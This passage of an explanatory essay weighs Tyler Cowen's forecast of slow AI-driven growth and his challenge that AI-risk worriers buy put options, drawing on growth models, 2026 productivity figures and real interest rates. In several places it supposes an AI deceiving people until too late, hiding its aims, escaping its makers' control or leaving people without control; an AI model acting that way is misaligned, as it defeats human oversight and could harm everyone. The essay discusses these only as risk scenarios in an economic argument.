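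Cowen's best answer is that GDP misses much of what AI will do. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 interview, he gives the example of a cure for pancreatic cancer. Statisticians have no earlier price to compare it with, so most of its value never appears in the growth rate. The growth rate also leaves out the free time an office worker gains by using AI to finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes. He thinks within about 40 years medicine will cure nearly everything that kills people, while each year's growth looks almost normal.

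This makes his two claims consistent, but it also limits his forecast to economic growth. If people can come to live in a different world while GDP grows at 2.5 per cent, that growth rate is poor evidence that AI is changing life slowly.

### AIs that make more AIs

When Cowen told Patel that nobody had a real model of fast diffusion, Patel answered that AIs can make more AIs. In the bottleneck example, more AIs help little if they can do only the AI's half of the work. If AIs and robots can also do the human half, the ceiling disappears, and a tenfold rise in both A and H raises output tenfold. Even if they replaced people only partly, so that people's share of the work fell from a half to a tenth, output could rise almost tenfold before human speed limited it.

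Cowen replied that the early nineteenth-century economists David Ricardo and Thomas Malthus had already understood this case, with people in place of AIs. As a population grows on a fixed amount of land, each additional worker adds less to output. If output is the square root of labour times land, for instance, doubling the labour raises output by only 41 per cent. For AI, the fixed input might be energy, as electricity is in Ely and Szentes's model.

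Patel pointed out that the world now has billions more people and many more ideas as a result, and Cowen granted that the classical economists had been too pessimistic. This is a large concession, because diminishing returns to labour hold for a given set of techniques, and people have kept inventing better ones since Ricardo's day. Cowen's argument applies to AI as a worker, but AI may also invent better techniques. He has a better reply to that in the Sana interview, where he says that most sciences will need physical experiments for at least the next 20 or 30 years, however clever the AI that proposes them. He imagines millions of people employed to run those experiments.

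Patel also cited China, which grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen answered that China started from an income of about $200 a head. Poor countries can grow by copying existing techniques, so China does not show that a rich country could grow as fast by inventing new ones. But Chinese officials, managers and workers did absorb change at that pace, which counts against the idea that human sluggishness alone keeps growth near 2 per cent. China could build new factories on farmland, though, while American AI companies have to overcome resistance from existing hospitals and universities.

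In a reply to the interview, Mowshowitz suggested that Cowen was committing a "lump of intelligence" fallacy by treating the amount of useful work for intelligence to do as fixed. The name comes from the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every newcomer takes somebody's job.

This criticism doesn't quite describe Cowen's argument, because in the bottleneck example more AI always adds something, though less each time. It applies better to his habit of holding everything else fixed, since people would also use plentiful intelligence to find energy, design robots and get around whatever was scarce. Mowshowitz accepts that energy could be a bottleneck, but says an economy would have to grow a lot before it reached that limit. He also thinks Cowen's forecast makes sense only if AI stops well short of superintelligence. Cowen and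 Mowshowitz therefore disagree largely about when machines will be able to do the human half of the work.

### A double standard?

Cowen told Patel that "no one's built a real model" of why diffusion should now be fast. But growth theory does contain models in which more minds mean faster growth, and he rejects them. In the model of the economist Paul Romer, the growth of ideas rises with the number of researchers. Charles Jones, whose work on extinction risk the previous section described, revised it so that ideas become harder to find. In simplified form,

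g = δR / Sᵝ,

where g is the growth rate of ideas, R is the number of researchers, S is the stock of ideas already found, δ is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. If β is 1, the number of researchers must double every time the stock of ideas doubles, merely to keep growth steady. If AIs can do research and their number grows faster than that, growth speeds up.

Cowen has some evidence against the simpler version. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* reports that inventors' share of the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020 while productivity growth lagged. Jones built his version to fit such facts by allowing research to become less efficient. Cowen objects that it still relies too heavily on one factor, population, and notes that Renaissance Florence produced its achievements with about 60,000 people.

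That is a reasonable criticism, but a few moments earlier Cowen had cited Jones as an authority. He said Jones was not predicting very rapid growth and asked, "Who am I to say different from the experts?" He accepts Jones's forecast but not the model Jones is best known for. In the February post he goes further and says the standard growth models and their offshoots will not give reliable answers about AI.

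Cowen's prediction of half a percentage point of extra growth needs support, because continuing the steady trend of the past 150 years would mean no extra growth. It is fair to ask more of people who predict a break with that trend than of someone who predicts a small change, and Cowen is open about guessing. The nearest he comes to supporting his figure is a comparison in the Sana interview with the late 1990s, when software and better inventory management raised American productivity growth by about that much. He concedes that AI is far better than the software of that time but argues that human adoption sets the limit, which is the point in dispute. He also asks the other side for a model while holding that models of this kind do not work, much as he asked AI-risk forecasters to model what he thought nobody could foresee.

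Other economists have since modelled the slow case. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* describes a model in which returns to extra intelligence level off because physical inputs, such as factories and clinical trials, grow slowly. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, treats the economy as a chain whose weak links are the tasks that machines cannot yet do. These could delay any acceleration for decades, but growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. Jones finished the article before taking leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic, a leading AI company.

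Economists who share Cowen's doubts about explosive growth can still expect much faster growth than he does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a reasonable baseline. After 30 years of 4.5 per cent growth, an economy would be about twice as large as it would be with 2 per cent growth. Slow diffusion is a good argument against 20 per cent growth, but it doesn't imply Cowen's specific estimate.

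In 2026 Cowen published a monograph on the decline of marginalism, the style of economics that explains choices by comparing the costs and benefits of a little more or a little less. According to New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026), he argues that economists' intuitions are becoming less useful, and he praises language models for succeeding without using most of what linguists and philosophers believed. If opaque methods can be trusted because they predict well, a formal model with readable assumptions is no longer the only mark of serious work. That weakens his demand that AI-risk forecasters produce a formal model but strengthens his demand that they test their claims against data. The monograph is also in tension with his reply to Patel, which makes the marginalist argument that each additional unit of intelligence is worth less.

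### Growth and adoption in 2026

Cowen has not changed his forecast. In the Sana interview, he says he would raise it at once if inefficient institutions began working as hard as they could to adopt AI, which he considers highly unlikely.

The latest American growth figures are strong, but a single quarter is little evidence against Cowen's view. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts growth at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, up from 2.2 per cent in the second quarter. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows rates as low as 0.1 per cent in early 2025. When the first estimate put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributed most of the improvement to goods that firms had produced but not sold. Spending on AI equipment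 also contributed, though less than it seemed to, because much of the equipment was imported. Such spending raises GDP whether or not anyone later uses the equipment productively.

Output per hour worked is a better measure. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but by only 2.1 per cent over the whole year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Economists still disagree about how much it rose in 2025. In Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), Cowen quoted Erik Brynjolfsson's estimate of about 2.7 per cent, nearly double the earlier average of 1.4 per cent. An Economist article, reprinted in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising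 generative AI adoption*, gives about 1.9 per cent, close to the long-run average.

In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote in March 2026 that the newest national data were showing signs of gains from AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* suggests that firms may instead have been shedding surplus hours left over from the downturn, which raises output per hour without new technology. Labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–2019, while output grew about as fast.

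Cowen expects such a small gain that confirming his forecast will take decades. If, for illustration, productivity growth varies from year to year around a known trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average over n years has a standard error of 1.5/√n. A gain of half a point would then reach two standard errors only after 36 years, while a gain of 2.5 points, roughly what Moll and Imas expect, would reach that threshold in two. Cowen asked others for models "tested against data", but data could not confirm his own forecast until about 2060, although a boom could refute it fairly soon.

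People have taken up AI much faster than they took up electricity. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. But Cowen claims that organisations are slow to rearrange their work around AI, and a count of users doesn't measure how quickly they do that.

Evidence from inside an AI company is more telling, because such a company has a strong incentive to remove human bottlenecks. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's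 leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI research is getting harder, as in Jones's equation, because AI's help might then be keeping progress steady.

### Slow growth and catastrophe

Slow growth in GDP does not by itself make catastrophe unlikely. Cowen expects about half of the economy to lag because schools, hospitals and government offices will adopt AI slowly. But an AI that escapes its makers' control could cause a catastrophe whether or not these institutions have adopted it, and so could a government that uses AI as a weapon. In August 2026 Cowen wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow the advance of AI itself. He told Patel that his main concern about progress is that people turn new technologies into instruments of war. Jones also forecasts slow growth and warns about cyberattacks,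 biological agents and autonomous weapons.

Bottlenecks make some disasters less likely. While an AI depends on people to run power stations and make chips, it has a reason to keep them alive, and slow adoption gives governments more time to notice trouble. How safe this makes us depends on which tasks machines still can't do, and the growth rate is a poor guide to which tasks those are. For example, American income per person kept growing at about 2 per cent a year after nuclear weapons gave a few governments the power to destroy whole cities within hours.

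## Should people who fear AI catastrophe bet against the stock market?

Cowen also judges AI-risk forecasters by what they do with their money. He argues that if they think catastrophe is likely, they should own something that gains value when share prices fall, and that if they own nothing of the kind, they probably don't believe what they say. He set this test in *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (Marginal Revolution, October 2024). He wrote there that effective altruists teach themselves all kinds of subjects, but he had never met one who understood finance to the same standard. He also listed ten of their answers that he considers wrong.

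Some of the ten objections are weak. When people ask why they should have to gamble, Cowen replies that the bet would be a hedge for anyone with their views. Other objections are harder to dismiss. One is that the world might end suddenly, because an AGI would have reason to deceive people until it was too late to cash in. Another is that nobody knows when the end will come. The list also includes the objections that shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offer far better returns than a bet against the market, and that nobody needs money if the world is ending soon. Cowen left readers to find the mistakes, but he told commenters that the bet could pay off before doom arrives, because prices only have to fall when people recognise that it might be coming.

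In another Marginal Revolution post that month (2024), Cowen used the claim that doom will be sudden to challenge the people who make it. If markets won't fall at all beforehand, he argued, then no event or argument before the end will persuade even a few more investors. He asked why anyone should hold a view today if twenty more years of evidence won't persuade others of it.

This is a good reply to someone who expects years of visible warning signs. It is weaker against the scenario he was discussing, in which a capable AI hides its aims, so the decisive evidence comes late. Newly persuaded investors might not sell their shares, either. Someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 60 per cent chance of a boom has good reason to keep them.

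### A panic before the end

In August 2026 the science writer Tom Chivers objected that Cowen was missing the point. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price, so they lose money if prices rise. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea. He also sees a smaller chance that AI kills everyone, in which case shorting would be pointless.

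Cowen replied in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* that people worried about AI can stay invested and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options. A put option pays out if an asset's price falls below a set level before a set date, and the buyer can lose no more than they paid for it. He thinks that in many of the bad scenarios, perhaps almost all, people would become very worried well before everyone dies, and the owner could cash in then. If worriers still don't buy puts, he suspects they sense, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all."

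Suppose, for illustration, that a share index stands at 7,000 and that $60 buys a one-year put with a set level of 4,900. If the index falls to 3,700, the put pays the difference of $1,200, or 20 times its cost. Suppose also that an AI disaster has a 3 per cent chance of happening in any year, and that in half of such disasters the money arrives in time to be useful. Each dollar spent on puts then returns, on average,

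0.03 × 0.5 × 20 = $0.30.

The hedge is worthwhile only if a dollar in the crash is worth more than 3.3 times as much to the investor as a dollar today. Under logarithmic utility, where each doubling of a person's spending adds the same amount to their well-being, that means the crash would have to cut the investor's spending by more than 70 per cent.

The example understates Cowen's case by counting only AI disasters, since puts also pay in ordinary crashes. If those returned another 60 cents on average, the total would be 90 cents and the hedge would cost very little. But the result depends on how often the money arrives in time. If that happened in one disaster out of 20 instead of one out of two, the return from AI disasters would fall from 30 cents to 3. Two people who agree that the yearly risk is 3 per cent can therefore reach opposite decisions about puts, so not buying them is poor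 evidence of insincerity.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #88* (2024), objects to calling the puts insurance. People insure their houses because they will need money more after a fire, but nobody will need money after extinction. This objection applies to bets on extinction itself, but it doesn't address Cowen's point about the panic beforehand. Mowshowitz grants that puts with strike prices far below the market could make sense at a reasonable price, alongside a large holding of shares. He warns that an investor who is right too early still loses. The leading short seller in *The Big Short*, the story of the 2008 housing crash, nearly went broke that way, he notes.

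One effective altruist took Cowen's advice and tried to design a hedge, with help from the AI model Claude. He assumed a 10 per cent chance of a very bad outcome 4 to 20 years away. Long-dated puts, gold and bets on market volatility were all unsuitable, mainly because protection over such a long period is expensive. One fund that gains when investors expect larger price swings had lost 90 per cent of its value in about five years. The Covid crash of 2020 lifted it only to its level of about three and a half years earlier. The illustrative put has the same problem, because someone who spends $10,000 a year on it will have spent $200,000 after 20 years, as much as its payout.

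He also considered a future in which AIs run most companies and trade with each other, so that share prices soar while people lose control. Puts would pay nothing then. He was sceptical of this scenario because conflict between AIs would probably be bad for markets, but in Ely and Szentes's model, an economy can keep producing machines while people consume less and less. He also complained that Cowen seemed to have made no impressive trades himself. That is a weak reply, since someone who expects roughly what other investors expect has no distinctive view to trade on.

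### Why worriers have bought shares

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, the political commentator Matthew Yglesias (2026) says the investment advice he has had from people worried about AI safety was mostly to buy. They told him to buy Nvidia, which he did, and to take a job at Anthropic for the shares, which he did not. Some recommend large holdings of call options on index funds, which pay off if the market rises sharply. These advisers believe that AI will transform the economy and might then kill everyone. The danger drives their views on policy, but the economic transformation, which optimists also expect, matters more for investment. Yglesias writes that the opposite view for an investor is "it's all a bubble".

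This explains why people who worry about AI own shares, but it doesn't fully answer Cowen, who asks only that they also buy some put options. He also argues that owning shares is too easy a test, because shares earn a normal return even for people who are wrong about AI. Yglesias himself finds it "a little embarrassing" that the safety view is so hard to tell apart from optimism about AI.

Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accepts that it is fair to ask people to bet on exactly what they predict. But he thinks it is almost never fair to say that people must not believe a prediction if they haven't adopted some investment strategy, since the strategy can lose money even if the prediction comes true. Some of his friends foresaw Covid and made eight times their money on short-term bets, but he knows of nobody who predicted both the market's fall and its rebound. He also asks what happened to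 markets during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American share prices dipped only slightly, which counts against Cowen's proposal because his hedge works only if investors panic when the danger becomes plain.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Borrowing is closer to a bet on extinction, because the borrower spends the money now and repays it only if the world survives. Mowshowitz took out a 30-year mortgage at a fixed 2.5 per cent in 2021, partly for this reason. If enough people borrowed more or saved less because they feared extinction, interest rates would rise.

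Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this into a way to read investors' expectations. They first posted the argument in January 2023 and last revised it in June 2026. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Either expectation should therefore raise the real interest rate, the rate after subtracting expected inflation. With logarithmic utility, the rule is roughly

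r = ρ + δ + g,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending later), δ is the yearly risk of extinction and g is the expected growth of consumption per person.

The same assumptions also give a value for shares. If dividends grow at rate g, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g, leaving aside the extra return investors want for ordinary risk. With impatience at 1 per cent, the results are:

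| What investors expect | Real interest rate | Share price, in years of dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 3% | 100 |
| 10% growth, no extinction risk | 11% | 100 |
| 2% growth, 3% yearly extinction risk | 6% | 25 |

Faster growth leaves the share price unchanged because higher dividends and the higher interest rate cancel out. Under other assumptions about how readily people shift spending over time, faster growth could raise or lower share prices, which is why Chow and colleagues consider them a poor guide to investors' expectations about AI. The last row supports Cowen on one point, since shares would lose three quarters of their value before anything had gone wrong if investors came to believe in a 3 per cent yearly risk of extinction.

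Using data on inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries, the three economists found that real interest rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth. None of the forecasts came close to the 30 per cent growth that the economists use to define transformative AI. In the original post, they noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. Cowen trusts the markets about catastrophe and says that prices "basically offer zero support" for the doomsayers' predictions.

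### Prices in late 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The usual measure is the yield on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), US government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Ten-year TIPS sold at a real yield of 1.94 per cent at a January 2026 auction, according to Tipswatch's *In a volatile week, auction of new 10-year TIPS* (2026). The yield rose from 2.63 to 2.92 per cent in a few days of November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). By early December it was 2.95 per cent, as Lange (2026) reports in *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*.

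The simple rule cannot separate growth from extinction risk. With impatience of 1 per cent, a real rate of 2.95 per cent fits ordinary growth of about 2 per cent and almost no extinction risk, but it fits growth of 1 per cent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent equally well. Real rates have risen since January, as believers in fast AI progress would predict, but government deficits, tighter monetary policy and companies' borrowing to build data centres can also raise them. The level is not extraordinary either. Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) puts the 30-year real yield at 3.05 per cent in July, the highest since the Treasury brought back that bond in 2010, but well below the peak of 4.40 per cent between 1998 and 2001.

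Share prices show no sign of widespread fear. When Lange wrote, the S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at about 7,290, roughly a quarter higher than when Cowen listed his ten bad answers. The Nasdaq 100, which gives more weight to the big AI companies, was roughly a third higher, at about 26,890. Investors evidently expect AI to make money, but they don't seem to expect either 30 per cent growth or extinction soon.

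### Could the market be wrong?

Market prices are stronger evidence against confident forecasts than against small risks. Suppose everyone were sure that growth would stay at 2 per cent for eight years and then jump to 30 per cent for two. By the rule above, the ten-year real rate would be about 8 per cent, far above anything in the TIPS market. If investors gave that future only a 10 per cent chance, the rate would be about 3.4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent if they gave it no chance. A 10 per cent chance of extinction within the decade would add about one percentage point, as much as the yield rose in 2026. Current yields are therefore strong evidence against the claim that investors expect an imminent takeoff, but only weak evidence against Chivers, who fears an unlikely disaster.

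Investors who think the market is wrong may also have little reason to correct it. Normally they can buy underpriced assets, and their buying raises the price. But the Effective Altruism Forum post *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* points out that a bet on transformative AI ties up their money until they are dead or so rich that they no longer care about the winnings. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect what investors know.) A savvy investor would instead spend more, and tens of millions of people would have to do the same before interest rates moved.

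This argument leaves out the profit from betting before other investors change their minds. If the real yield on a 30-year bond with a single payment at the end rose from 3 to 6 per cent, its price would fall by more than half, and anyone who had bet against it could take the profit immediately. Cowen makes the same point about puts, and both bets work only if other investors change their minds in time.

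More seriously, the rule may not hold for AI. Uncertainty makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which some people own risky assets and others do not. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in his model rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains go to people who own risky assets, and those who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Low rates would then be weak evidence of how fast the whole economy will grow.

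The best direct evidence also doesn't fit the simple rule well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner. Under the rule, faster progress should have raised yields, whether investors expected growth or extinction.

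Taken literally, the falls mean that each release led investors to lower their forecast of annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or an end to scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to almost three points, which is hard to believe because investors had shown so little sign of fearing extinction beforehand. Andrews and Farboodi call the numbers surprisingly large and discuss other explanations, including Maresca's and the possibility that AI makes wealthy people richer and they put much of the gain into safe bonds.

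Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) presented an early version of the study and answered its title's question with "No". In their July 2026 version, the two economists conclude from the same pattern of falling yields that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.
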